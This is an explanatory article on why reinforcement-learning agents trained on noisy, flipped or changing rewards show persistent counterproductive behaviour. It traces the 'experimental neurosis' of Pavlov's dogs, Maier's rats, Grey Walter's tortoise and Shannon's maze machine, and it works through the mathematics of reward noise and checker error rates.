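# Neurotic-like behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents trained on inconsistent rewards

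## How an agent learns from reward, and what "neurotic-like" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error from numerical rewards and punishments. This feedback is often inconsistent, meaning that rewards differ between occasions the agent cannot tell apart. For example, a sensor may misread, a human trainer may change their mind, or a route that earned a reward yesterday may earn none today. Agents that learn from inconsistent feedback may waver between two plans, avoid safe places, or take a small immediate reward when a better one is a few steps away. Some researchers call this behaviour neurotic, a word Ivan Pavlov had already used for laboratory dogs disturbed by conflicting conditioning tasks.

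In a simple example, a robot stands at a fork between two corridors, each with a charging dock at the end. The left dock always gives 10 units of charge and the right dock always gives 11. The trip ends when the robot docks. One move takes the robot from the fork into a corridor, and a second takes it to the dock. Inside a corridor, it can drive on or turn back.

### States, rewards and values

The robot's state is its situation at a given moment: at the fork, in the left corridor or in the right one. An action is something it can do there, and the reward is the number that follows, here the units of charge. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Most of the theory also assumes the Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present state, not on earlier ones. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that this assumption simplifies the mathematics.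 But if the robot's state leaves out something that matters, such as which of two trainers is on duty, the difference shows up only as unexplained variation in reward.

Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent multiplies a reward that comes one move later by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and a reward that comes two moves later by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, going right at the fork is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0, so the right corridor is slightly better.

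The choice of γ shapes behaviour even when rewards are reliable. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a row of three squares where only the exit at the lower end gives a reward. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the immediate reward, so only the last step before the exit has any value. At γ = 1 all future rewards count equally. In the middle square, a step away from the exit is then worth as much as a step towards it, because the agent can always come back, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. At γ = 0.9 the agent favours the shortest path. An agent may therefore wander because of its γ rather than because of faulty feedback.

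### One update of a value estimate

The robot does not start out knowing the 9.9 and the 9.0. It keeps a value estimate for each action in each state, a running guess at the total discounted reward that will follow, and corrects the guess as it goes. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, uses this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate for action a in state s, r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The quantity in square brackets is the surprise, which is what the agent now has reason to expect minus what it expected before. The learning rate α is the fraction of the surprise that the agent adds to its old estimate.

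Suppose the robot's estimate for going right at the fork is 8, which is too low, and its estimate for driving on inside the right corridor is 11, which is correct. It goes right and earns nothing for entering the corridor, so r = 0. The best action from there is to drive on, so the new expectation is 0 + 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and the surprise is 9.9 − 8 = 1.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for going right rises by 0.19, to 8.19. Each further trip to the right closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 9.9.

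Value spreads backwards from the place where reward arrives. In Murphy's row of squares, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the square next to the exit gets a value of 1 on the first run, the square before it gets 0.9 on the second, and the farthest square gets 0.81 on the third. A learning rate of 1 works in an example this simple, but the newest experience then replaces the old estimate entirely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the newest experience contributes a tenth of the new estimate, and the influence of older experiences fades gradually.

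Murphy states that Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge on the true optimal values if the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks its learning rate in a suitable way. Real agents meet neither of the last two conditions exactly, and much of the trouble with inconsistent rewards arises because of this.

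### From estimates to choices

An agent also needs a rule for choosing actions based on its estimates. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest current estimate. This fails at the fork if the left estimate has settled at its correct value of 9.0 while the right estimate is at 8.19. Seven more trips to the right would raise the right estimate above 9.0, but the robot keeps going left, and Q-learning updates an estimate only when the agent takes that action, so the right estimate stays at 8.19.

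The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With ε = 0.1 and two corridors, the robot goes right on about 5% of its visits to the fork, so the seven trips it needs take about 140 visits on average.

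Softmax choice (also called Boltzmann exploration) makes the probability of an action rise smoothly with its estimated value:

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b open to the agent, and τ is the temperature. With correct estimates of 9.0 and 9.9, the robot goes right 71% of the time at a temperature of 1, more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1, and only 52% of the time at 10, which is close to chance.

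The two rules behave very differently when estimates are nearly equal. Murphy compares ε-greedy at ε = 0.1 with softmax at τ = 1. For estimates of 4.90 and 5.10, ε-greedy takes the second action 95% of the time and softmax takes it 55% of the time. If the estimates change to 5.05 and 4.95, those figures fall to 5% and about 48%. A change of 0.15 in each estimate is therefore enough to reverse which action an ε-greedy agent usually takes. Softmax changes more gradually, but at a fixed temperature it keeps dividing its choices between nearly equal actions however long training lasts, so neither rule is steadier in general.

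Random choice can also look like indecision. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, attribute what they call dithering to the lack of persistence in ε-greedy. The agent draws each random action independently, so the chance of exploring steadily in one direction shrinks exponentially with distance. On an open grid with four directions and ε = 0.1, three random steps in a row in the same unfavoured direction come up about once in 64,000 attempts. The agent mostly steps to one side of its usual path and returns. Dabney and colleagues reduce this jitter by repeating each random action for a random number of steps, without changing the greedy policy. An observer should therefore check an agent's choice rule before attributing jitter to something it has learned.

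### Four behaviours that an observer can count

Words like "erratic" and "impulsive" are more useful when they are defined by counts of what a robot does. Without counts, they are loose, and it is easy to apply them to a robot because of how it looks on video.

Behaviour is erratic when choices in the same state vary even though neither the surroundings nor the rewards on offer have changed. The natural way to measure this is to count how often the robot's choice at the fork differs from its choice on the previous visit. The choice rule produces some switching by itself, so only switching beyond that baseline needs another explanation. A settled ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 switches on 9.5% of visits, and a settled softmax robot that goes right 71% of the time switches on 41%.

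Indecisive behaviour is switching or stalling without progress within a single attempt. A robot that takes the left corridor on one attempt and the right on the next, following each to its end, may be erratic but is not indecisive. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) proposes several measures for robots that plan routes on a grid: how often the first step of the plan alternates, how much of the plan's opening changes from one round of planning to the next, the ratio of planning to movement, and the progress made per time step. For the robot at the fork, the simplest measure is how many times it enters a corridor and turns back. Turning back once on the way to the better dock delays the reward by two moves and cuts its value from 9.9 to about 8.0. This loss of nearly 1.9 is larger than the 0.9 the robot would lose by going straight to the worse dock.

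An agent is avoidant if it never takes a harmless option. An ε-greedy robot sometimes picks at random from all its options, so "never" here means no more often than those random picks alone would produce. The observer also needs independent evidence that the option is harmless, because the robot's own record cannot show this if the robot has stopped choosing it.

"Impulsive" covers two things that are worth counting separately. One is preferring a small early reward to a larger later one. If a charging pad at the fork gave 3 units at once and ended the trip, a robot that took it would give up the 9.9 it could have had from the right corridor. But with γ = 0.2, the right corridor would be worth only 2.2, and taking the pad would be correct. The designer chooses γ, as Murphy notes, so the fair test uses the discount factor the designer intended for the task.

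The other kind of impulsiveness is acting before gathering enough evidence. Acting quickly is sometimes the better policy, so speed alone does not show this impulsiveness. For example, a robot that doesn't know which dock is better earns 9.45 on average by picking a corridor blindly. If it spent one move finding out and then chose correctly, it would earn 0.9 × 9.9, or about 8.9. This impulsiveness is therefore measured by how often the agent commits itself when one more observation would, on average, have increased its reward by more than the delay reduced it.

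### The working definition

None of these behaviours is a fault in itself. Neurotic-like behaviour is behaviour that persistently gets an agent less reward than it could have had, although each step follows from what the agent has learned. The term describes only behaviour and does not imply anything about feelings. It is narrower than Howard's usage, in which a machine is neurotic when its behaviour looks counterproductive to an observer anchored in reality but follows an internally coherent logic.

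To meet the definition, behaviour must lower the agent's reward, persist and result from learning. Comparing the agent's average reward with that of another policy that uses the same sensors in the same environment shows whether the first condition holds. The comparison uses averages because a good policy can still do badly on a single run. By this test, much odd-looking behaviour is not neurotic-like. For example, agents that play the video game Breakout often jerk the paddle back and forth while the ball is far away, but they lose no reward by doing so if movement carries no penalty and the paddle gets back in time.

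Persistence means that the behaviour survives further training over a period that the experimenter fixes in advance. To check that the behaviour was learned, the experimenter can switch off all random choice and see whether it remains, then reset the value estimates and see whether it disappears. A robot that veers left because of a jammed wheel would fail the second check, since it would still veer left after the reset.

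Howard draws a similar boundary using the example of a satellite navigation system in the Czech Republic that kept choosing a closed stretch of motorway, sending the driver round the same loop several times. Howard attributes the switching to misleading circumstances and a planner that failed to update its model, and does not count it as neurotic because it was neither unnecessary nor self-inflicted. This reasoning is a little hard to defend, since a failure to update is surely a fault inside the machine. Requiring neurotic-like behaviour to originate in learning gives a clearer reason to exclude the case, because the system had learned nothing from its trips that could have caused the loop.

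An agent that explores in the ordinary way can lose reward without being neurotic-like. Early in training, the ε-greedy robot mostly goes left and loses 0.9 on each of those trips. This loss is temporary, because its occasional trips to the right eventually lift the right-hand estimate past 9.0 and the robot changes its habit. If the designer then leaves ε at 0.1, the robot still goes left on 5% of visits and loses an average of 0.045 per visit indefinitely. This loss is not neurotic-like either, because it comes from the random picks and vanishes when the designer switches them off. The greedy robot stuck at 8.19, by contrast, loses 0.9 on every trip permanently because of a value it learned and never revisits.

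Now suppose the right corridor contains an open stairwell. On one trip in four the robot falls in and loses 20 units, and on the other three it docks as before. Going right is then worth 0.9 × (0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 20), or about 2.9, against 9.0 for going left. A robot that always goes left is therefore making the better choice, though it might look phobic to a visitor because it passes up the richer dock every time. If a caretaker then covers the stairwell, going right is worth 9.9 again. A robot that keeps going left for thousands of trips afterwards, because its estimate for the right corridor still reflects the falls, now meets all three conditions, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

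## Experimental neurosis in animals and in the first learning robots

Experimental neurosis is lasting disturbed behaviour produced in laboratory animals by conflicting or insoluble conditioning tasks. Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, introduced the term in the 1920s after a painless task caused a dog to break down. Builders of early learning robots took the word "neurosis" from this work. According to Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, one of them, the British physiologist William Grey Walter, had studied conditioning with a team of Pavlov's students.

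### The dog, the circle and the ellipse

A conditioned reflex is an animal's learned response to a signal, such as salivating at a sound that regularly comes before food. *Ivan Pavlov, Conditioned Reflexes and Experimental Neuroses* (Boakes, 2023) explains that the dog in Pavlov's laboratory stood on a bench in a light harness while its saliva drained through a tube in its cheek. The experimenters measured the response by the amount of saliva.

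Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes an experiment in which his colleague Nadezhda Shenger-Krestovnikova tested how finely a dog can distinguish shapes. She fed the dog whenever she projected a bright circle onto a screen, but not when she projected an ellipse of the same area and brightness. The first ellipse was twice as long as wide, and the dog soon salivated only for the circle. She then made the ellipse rounder in stages, with axes in the ratio 3:2, then 4:3 and so on, up to 9:8.

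The dog only partly learned to tell the 9:8 ellipse from the circle. Over three more weeks of training it got worse, until it could not tell them apart at all. The dog had always been quiet, but now it squealed and wriggled in its stand, tore off the apparatus attached to its skin, bit through the tubes that led to the observer's room, and barked violently when the staff brought it in. It could no longer tell even the 2:1 ellipse from the circle. Retraining on that easy pair took twice as long as the original training, and the dog calmed down as it relearned. It then learned the finer distinctions faster than before. When the experimenters reintroduced the 9:8 ellipse, the dog distinguished it perfectly the first time but not at all after that, and the whole disturbance returned. The experimenters stopped there, so nobody knows how long the second breakdown would have lasted.

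In Shenger-Krestovnikova's experiment, food always followed the circle and never the ellipse. Once the dog could no longer tell them apart, what looked to it like one shape sometimes brought food and sometimes did not. A consistent reward can therefore become inconsistent for a learner whose senses cannot distinguish the stimuli.

This accounts for the dog's failure at 9:8. It may also explain why the dog could no longer tell the 2:1 ellipse from the circle, because a learner that shares its estimates among similar shapes would carry the confusion from the hard pair to the easy one. The same account doesn't explain the barking and biting. Pavlov attributed the whole disturbance to a collision in the brain between excitation, which the circle aroused, and inhibition, which the dog needed to hold back its response to the ellipse. Boakes points out that Pavlov's picture of how these processes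 spread across the cortex was already out of date by about 1900.

Pavlov's laboratory had seen something similar about ten years earlier, in dogs that learned to treat an electric shock as a signal for food. Maria Erofeeva started with a weak current and raised it gradually until the dogs salivated calmly at a very strong one. The first dog kept this habit for many months. The experimenters then began applying the shock to new places on its skin. The dog stayed calm at several of them, but a shock at one more place set off a violent defensive reaction, and from then on even a very weak current at the original spot did the same. Two more dogs broke down in the same way, one of them at the ninth new place. One of the three could begin retraining after three months, but the other two did not recover even after a longer break.

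The disturbances varied greatly in length. Pavlov mentions one that cleared up in 36 days and another in which the dog lost its positive reflexes for many months. The same treatment could also affect dogs in opposite ways. When his colleague Petrova trained two dogs with shock as a food signal, the excitable one could no longer hold back its responses and the quiet one stopped responding. After several months the experimenters gave the excitable dog potassium bromide, and its reflexes returned to normal by the tenth day. The quiet dog did not improve on bromide but recovered after a very long rest. With one or two dogs in each experiment, it is hard to say how much the drug or the rest contributed.

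### Masserman's cats and Maier's rats

The American psychiatrist Jules Masserman built conflict into the task more directly. In the experiments he summarised for a general audience in *Experimental Neuroses* (Masserman, 1950), cats first learned to work a switch that dropped a food pellet into a box. Some then received a jet of air across the nose as they lifted the lid, and others received a shock from a grid they had to cross to reach the food. *Small Jets of Air Make Cats Neurotic*, an excerpt that Scientific American later reprinted, describes cats that hesitated to approach the switch, some that lost interest in mice, and one that tried to shrink into the wall of its cage. *Time* magazine reported that the work involved about 200 animals over three years and described a cat that refused food for days at a time.

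Masserman's evidence is weak. As Boakes notes, his reports lack details of methods and results, and he did not use an observer blind to each cat's treatment. He also had no fixed criterion for neurosis, and counted a cat as neurotic whether it went from quiet to restless or from active to passive. A study from the late 1930s, which appears to have inspired him, provides a clearer figure for duration. The researchers gave six cats ten seconds to open a food box after a signal, and shocked them if they were late. Five never learned to respond in time, and their disturbed behaviour lasted at least two months.

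It is also doubtful that Masserman's cats faced inconsistent feedback. If the air jet came every time a cat lifted the lid, then lifting the lid always brought both food and an unpleasant blast of air. An agent that adds up its rewards would open the box if the reward from the food outweighed the penalty from the jet, and leave it alone otherwise. The cats' conflict was between two consequences of one action rather than between different results on different occasions.

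Norman Maier's experiments with rats fit the definition of inconsistent feedback much better. Maier used the Lashley jumping stand, a small platform from which a rat jumps at one of two windows, each covered by a card. One card is black with a white circle and the other is white with a black circle. If the window is unlocked, the rat knocks the card down and lands on a platform with food. If it is locked, the rat hits the card and falls into a net.

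*An Experimental Analysis of Abnormal Fixation in the Rat* (Gladin, 1953) describes the procedure. The rats first learned to jump at both windows with neither locked. The experimenter then locked the windows at random, so that any choice of card or side led to food on half of the ten daily trials. Most rats soon refused to jump, and the experimenter forced them with shocks, taps on the tail or a jet of air. A typical rat varied its choices for a short period, then jumped to the same side every time. This phase lasted between 80 and 240 trials, or 8 to 24 days.

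Maier then made the problem soluble. One card always hid food, the other always hid a locked window, and the cards swapped sides at random. A rat could get food every time by following the food card, but it still got food half the time if it kept jumping to its usual side. Maier called a rat "fixated" if it kept to its side for 200 trials. When he and his students pooled three studies, 24 of the 34 rats were fixated and only ten had learned to follow the card.

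During the insoluble phase, a rat loses no food by always jumping left, because every other policy also earns food half the time. Only after the experimenter changes the rule does the rat lose food by jumping left every time, missing about 100 meals over 200 trials. The habit therefore becomes neurotic-like even though the rat's behaviour hasn't changed.

The fixated rats did notice the cards. They hesitated longer when the locked card was on their usual side, and often jumped at it weakly, which softened the blow. Maier took this to mean that a rat knew which card was locked but could not act on that knowledge, and he compared the habit to a compulsion. Gladin reports a simpler suggestion from the psychologist Ernest Hilgard, that the rat may have stopped considering the other window and used the cards only to predict the result of the jump it was going to make anyway. The rat would then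 resemble the greedy robot at the fork, which cannot correct its estimate of a corridor it never enters.

### Was it contradiction, or pain?

All these animals were confined in apparatus, and many received shocks or air jets. The disturbance may have come from this treatment and had little to do with contradictory signals.

The best evidence for the pain explanation comes from Joseph Wolpe, a South African psychiatrist who repeated a version of Masserman's experiment in the late 1940s. As Boakes describes it, Wolpe trained six cats to approach food at the sound of a buzzer, then shocked them as they were about to take it. Six other cats heard a hooter followed by a shock, with no feeding task and so no conflict over food. This second group developed many of the same symptoms, including anxiety in the cage and refusal to eat meat there even after one to three days without food. Shock in a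 cage is therefore enough to produce much of what Masserman had attributed to conflict. But Wolpe did not test conflict without shock, so his experiment cannot show whether conflict alone would have had an effect.

An experiment by Howard Liddell, an American researcher who had visited Pavlov, complicates both explanations, contradiction and pain. In 1927 he increased the number of metronome-shock pairings per session from 10 to 20. A normal sheep became agitated and remained so even in later sessions without signals or shocks, while its twin, whose thyroid gland the researchers had removed, stayed calm. The metronome reliably predicted the shock, and Liddell described the shocks in his experiments as so weak that people could barely feel them on a wet fingertip, so repetition under restraint may have been enough to cause the agitation.

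The clearest counterexample is a single dog trained to distinguish a circle from an ellipse, which received food or no food but never a shock. Confinement alone is also an unlikely cause, because the dog had stood quietly in the same stand throughout the easier stages.

Klee, one of Maier's students, compared rats that had been fed every time they jumped to one side with rats that had faced the insoluble problem. After 160 trials, both groups had to learn to follow a card. In the first group 83.4% learned to do so, compared with 25% in the second. Gladin notes that food was the only incentive to jump in one of Klee's experiments, so goading does not seem to be necessary for fixation. But the rats still hit locked windows and fell, and Solomon (1964) counts bumping into a locked door as a punishment in itself. Gladin also doubts that the comparison was fair, because rats used to constant success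 would notice at once when half their jumps began to fail, whereas rats from the insoluble problem would still succeed on half the jumps to their usual side.

*The reinforcement variable in response fixation* (Waite, 1956) reviews several attempts to explain fixation as ordinary learning. Wolpe thought that a forced jump became a strong habit because it ended the air blast. Feldman tested this with data from two experiments, one with air blasts and one with shocks, and found no sign that rats forced to jump more often had stronger fixations. Farber, however, found that shocks in a simple T-shaped maze did make rats slower to give up a choice that was no longer rewarded. Pain can therefore strengthen a habit, even if the amount of goading doesn't explain Maier's results.

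Another explanation is occasional reward. Animals usually take longer to abandon a habit that was rewarded some of the time than one that was always rewarded. Wilcoxon gave one group of rats food on every jump to one side, and 38% of them fixated. In a second group, one side was rewarded half the time and the other never, and 92% fixated. In a third group, every choice was rewarded half the time, as in Maier's insoluble problem, and 58% fixated. Fixation was therefore most common in a group that had a better side to choose. Waite objects that Wilcoxon's procedure differed from Maier's and that rats rewarded half the time might still have been frustrated. Feldman later guided rats to the same side for 160 trials, with food half the time, and none of them fixated afterwards. Occasional reward therefore seems not to be enough unless the rat makes the choice itself.

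Two later experiments did not use the jumping stand. *Some Effects of Reward on the Strength of Position Stereotypes* reports that 24 of 41 rats formed a habit of going to one side when they faced an insoluble problem in a water apparatus. *Immunization and helplessness phenomena in the rat in a nonaversive situation* describes an experiment with no unpleasant stimulation but still interprets the results as learned helplessness, which is poor learning after a period in which nothing an animal did made a difference. According to the paper, rats in an earlier study of this kind had developed strong preferences for one side, so an ordinary habit could explain their poor performance.

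Random reward, then, can probably leave a rat with a counterproductive habit without any shock, though punishment can make such a habit stronger. There is much weaker evidence that contradiction causes the more dramatic disturbances, such as refusing food or cowering. Koch (2019), in *The uses of trauma in experiment*, describes how experimental psychologists grew sceptical of the conflict theory and eventually rejected neurosis as a disease entity. In the 1960s researchers began to emphasise the animal's loss of control instead.

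Pavlov was cautious about applying his results to people. In *The experimental results obtained with animals in their application to man*, he asks for even greater care with the nervous system than with the heart or digestion. A robot is less like a dog than a person is, but it is useful because it has no pain to complicate the explanation. If its behaviour goes wrong, the cause must lie in its signals, circuits or surroundings.

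### Grey Walter's learning tortoise

Around 1950 Walter built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. The original model, *Machina speculatrix*, steered towards moderate light and backed away from obstacles when its shell touched them. It did not learn. Walter then designed a learning circuit, CORA (Conditioned Reflex Analogue), and called a tortoise with this circuit *Machina docilis*.

Boden explains that if a neutral signal was often followed closely by one that already produced a response, CORA eventually produced the response to the neutral signal alone. The link faded unless the pairing was repeated now and then. This was Pavlovian conditioning, not reinforcement learning in the modern sense, because the circuit kept no estimate of future reward and did not compare actions. "Food" was a light in a hutch, and "trouble" was a touch on the shell.

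Walter described the first training in *Discussions on Child Development*. The tortoise had to get round a stool to reach its food. He blew a police whistle and kicked the machine, and after about a dozen repetitions it treated the whistle as a sign of an obstacle. When he then took the stool away and blew the whistle, the tortoise steered round the place where the stool had been.

The tortoise had learned successfully and the room had then changed, which hardly amounts to a neurosis. It had only one sound to recognise, so its discrimination was not at fault, and the feedback during training was sound because the whistle had regularly come with a kick. The whistle was out of date once the stool had gone, but the detour took the tortoise only a little time, and the link would have faded if Walter had stopped kicking.

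Walter's next experiment was closer to Shenger-Krestovnikova's. He used a British police whistle, which sounds two notes together, or a single note if one of its slots is blocked. He fitted the tortoise with two tuned circuits, each meant to respond to one note. He blew one note before the tortoise touched an object, so that the note would come to mean "obstacle", and the other before the tortoise detected the light, so that this note would come to mean "food".

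In the *Discussions* account, Walter found that sounding both notes was "almost always disastrous". The tortoise went off to the dark side of the room and ran in circles there for about five minutes, no longer responding to stimulation. Walter called this "a sort of sulk". In his 1972 account in *Seminars in Psychiatry*, however, the food note alone made the tortoise dodge and dither for minutes, and he explained that it had not discriminated between the notes well enough.

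These two versions suggest different faults. If both notes sounded, the machine received contradictory instructions that were absent from its training, and distinguishing the notes perfectly would not have helped. If the food note alone caused the trouble, the contradiction arose inside the machine, because that note also triggered the response to an obstacle. Both accounts could be right if the tuned circuits overlapped, since the food note would then have partly activated both circuits. Boden mentions a later manuscript in which Walter describes some of the tortoise's reflexes as overriding others. If avoidance overrode approach, a mixed signal would have made the tortoise dodge. This is a guess, because Walter's two descriptions contain no record of individual trials.

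Walter paired each note with its own outcome in both versions, so the reward did not cause the problem. He attributed it to poor discrimination, so on his account the tortoise, like Pavlov's dog at the 9:8 ellipse, could not follow its trainer's consistent rule.

Some of the odd behaviour may not have required a conflict. According to Boden, an ordinary tortoise in the dark ran its drive motor at half speed and its steering motor at full speed. Its normal wiring would therefore have made it run in circles once it had wandered into the dark part of the room. The conflict is needed only to explain why it went there and why it stopped responding.

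Walter listed three remedies and named them after treatments for people: rest, shock and surgery. Rest meant leaving the tortoise alone until the effect of the training wore off and it found its way home. Shock meant switching the circuits off and starting again with a clean memory. Surgery, which he found the most satisfactory, meant cutting out the learning circuit. All three remove what the machine has learned, so their success fits the view that the trouble came from learning rather than a mechanical fault. But surgery also removes the ability to learn anything new. In the case he described, the behaviour wore off while the tortoise was resting, so the case does not show whether the behaviour would have survived further training, as the working definition of neurotic-like behaviour requires.

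It is also unclear whether CORA was ever a mobile robot. Boden states that it worked only as a static box on a bench and that Walter never built it into a mobile tortoise, although he did connect it to the circuitry of a moving one. The surviving box, which Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, 'CORA', England, 1950-1953* dates to about 1953, measures 330 by 230 by 310 millimetres. But Walter's book *The Living Brain* contains circuit diagrams for both a tortoise version and a bench version, and he also showed photographs in which a lamp on the machine's back traced its path round the stool. In January 1951, a newspaper reported from a conference in Paris that a mobile Cora had learned to respond to a whistle after 20 pairings with a torch. It seems likely that a mobile CORA existed for a short time, perhaps as a temporary connection between the box and a tortoise. Even so,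 the evidence for its "neurosis" is Walter's own account, which he gave in two versions.

### Shannon's maze machine

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed a different learning machine at the 1951 Macy conference on cybernetics. An online history, *Maze-Solving Mouse*, dates the machine to about 1950 and distinguishes it from Theseus, the better-known mouse that Shannon presented in 1952. Two motors moved a sensing finger through a maze of 25 squares with movable partitions. When the finger reached the goal, a lamp lit, a bell rang and the motors stopped.

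As Shannon explained in the conference proceedings, the machine stored only the direction in which the finger had last left each square. There are four possible directions, so two relays per square were enough. At first the finger explored by trial and error. Once it had found the goal, the machine switched to a goal strategy and moved the finger in the stored direction from each square.

In an unchanged maze, this method cannot go round in circles. If the finger last left square A for square B, it must have left B later, unless B was the goal. Each remembered step therefore leads either to the goal or to a square with a more recent exit, so the path can never return to an earlier square and must end at the goal.

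This guarantee no longer holds if someone moves a partition. Suppose the old route to the goal led through A, and a partition now blocks the remembered way out of A. The finger tries another side and moves into B. The memory for B directs it to C, the memory for C directs it to D, and the memory for D directs it back to A, which was on the old route. The finger then enters B again and keeps circling through the same four squares.

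Shannon called this a vicious circle, or a "singing condition", an engineer's term for a system that keeps oscillating. An audience member called it a neurosis, and Shannon agreed. He confirmed that the machine could get into this state only after it had learned something. He had built in what he called an "antineurotic circuit", with a counter that stopped the behaviour at the twenty-fourth count, after the finger had gone round the circle about six times. The machine then went back to exploring.

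Rebecca Lemov's *Running Amok in Labyrinthine Systems*, published in Limn, gives a different account, in which the machine could never leave its loop without outside input. That would be true of the machine without its counter, but the proceedings are clear that the counter ended the loop.

Six rounds of four squares make 24 moves, which is also the longest possible route through 25 squares without visiting any square twice. A finger still following its memory beyond 24 moves must therefore have revisited a square. Whether or not Shannon chose the number for that reason, it lets every direct route finish and stops every loop. The circuit did not need to recognise the loop or find the moved partition. When a participant asked whether it could tell that it was "psycho" or only that it had been going on too long, Shannon said the latter. Howard's measure of progress per time step would also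 detect a loop, since a complete circle makes no progress.

The circuit reacts late and starts again from exploration, even if only one partition has moved. It also depends on the maze's size, which limits how long success can take. A robot in an open building has no such limit, and if its rewards are noisy as well as changeable, a run of failures may not mean anything has changed.

Shannon's machine looped because the maze had changed and the remembered directions no longer matched it. The goal still counted as success, and the finger still felt the partitions correctly. If reaching the goal counts as the reward, the loop would meet the working definition of neurotic-like behaviour in a machine without the counter, because it would keep the machine from the goal indefinitely and clearing the memory would end it. With the counter, the loop wasted about 24 moves.

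## The kinds of inconsistent feedback, and which of them change what is best to do

Pavlov's dog could not tell two shapes apart, and Shannon's machine relied on its memory of a maze that had since changed. Unreliable sensors and careless trainers can mislead an agent in other ways. Some kinds of bad feedback only slow learning, while others change which policy earns the most reward, so even an agent that learns perfectly from them behaves oddly.

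To separate these cases, it helps to distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer wants the agent to earn, from the delivered reward, which is the number the agent receives and the only one it can learn from. Five things can go wrong for the robot at the fork, whose left dock gives 10 units of charge and whose right dock gives 11:

- The charge meter misreads by a random amount, with an average error of zero. This is reward noise.
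- A trainer sends +1 when the robot docks on the right and −1 when it docks on the left, but the radio link delivers the opposite with some fixed probability, the flip rate. These are flipped rewards.
- The right dock gives 16 units by day and 6 by night, and the robot has no clock. Two situations look alike to it but pay differently.
- The right dock gives 11 units until someone fits a weaker charger, and 5 units from then on. This is volatility.
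- A faulty contact makes the meter read 15 on every visit to the left dock, although only 2 units reach the battery. This is a systematic error confined to one state.

The faulty contact gives the robot the same reading every time, so its feedback is not strictly inconsistent. It belongs with the others because the behaviour it causes can look just as strange, and because collecting more readings, the usual remedy for noise, does not help.

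### Noise that averages out

The true value of an action is the average reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here E means the average over everything random. If the meter adds an error that averages zero, the average reading is still the average of r, so the equation, its solution and the best policy stay the same. Going right at the fork is still worth 9.9, and going left is still worth 9.0.

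The error has to average zero for each action separately. A meter that reads 1.5 units too high on the left and 1.5 too low on the right averages zero error across the two docks, but it makes the left dock look better, at 11.5 against 9.5.

Noise makes the robot take longer to learn which dock is better. With a perfect meter, one visit to each dock shows that the right one gives more reward. If each reading instead has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 units, the robot can average its readings. After n visits to each dock, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 5√(2/n). After 200 visits to each dock, this falls to 0.5, half the true difference, and the robot still has about a 2% chance of ranking the docks wrongly. If the error doubles to 10 units, the robot needs 800 visits to each dock for the same accuracy.

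The same holds for methods that adjust the policy directly instead of estimating values. One of the oldest, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that independent zero-mean noise leaves the average direction of these adjustments unchanged and affects only how much they vary.

Rare errors can still do harm if they are large and all in one direction. If the left meter reads 1,000 on one visit in a hundred and is correct otherwise, its average reading is 19.9, and the robot learns to go left. Two analyses of Q-learning, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), address this kind of feedback, in which an adversary can replace a fraction of the readings with any value. The learner may still be able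 to recover, because most readings at each dock are correct and it can give less weight to extreme ones.

### Flipped rewards

Suppose the radio link flips the trainer's +1 and −1 with probability e. When the true reward is r, the average delivered reward is

(1 − e) r + e (−r) = (1 − 2e) r

With a flip rate of e = 0.1, docking on the right brings an average reward of +0.8 and docking on the left −0.8. If the flip rate is the same everywhere and below 0.5, all expected rewards and values shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero. Each reward is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and the robot learns nothing from it, however many trips it makes. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, and the robot learns to prefer the left dock. The feedback is still informative, because a designer who knew about the problem could reverse the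 sign.

Learning becomes very slow well before e reaches 0.5, because the difference between the docks shrinks while the variation in delivered rewards grows. The number of trips needed for a given level of confidence is proportional to 4e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)², so a flip rate of 0.4 requires about 43 times as many trips as a flip rate of 0.1, and 0.45 requires 176 times as many.

Flip rates that differ from place to place can change the best policy. Suppose the right dock always earns a true reward of +1, and the left dock earns +1 on 80% of trips and −1 on the rest, an average of 0.6. If the link flips 40% of the rewards sent from the right dock but only 10% of those from the left, the robot receives an average of 0.2 from the right dock and 0.48 from the left, so it goes left.

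The factor 1 − 2e also turns up in the training of language models. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training in which an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests, marks each of the model's answers right or wrong. If the checker passes a share δ_FP of wrong answers and fails a share δ_FN of right ones, the result depends on

J = 1 − δ_FP − δ_FN

which equals 1 − 2e when both error rates are e. In their model, wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. At exactly zero there is no systematic movement either way. As long as J is positive, checking errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The model must already give a right answer occasionally, because training can only strengthen answers that it produces.

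This reassuring result comes from a setting where the model gives one complete answer to each question and training compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Any amount that the errors add equally to all rewards therefore cancels out. It does not cancel out for a robot that moves step by step, because the robot's actions affect how many rewards it collects.

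### When flips make wandering worthwhile

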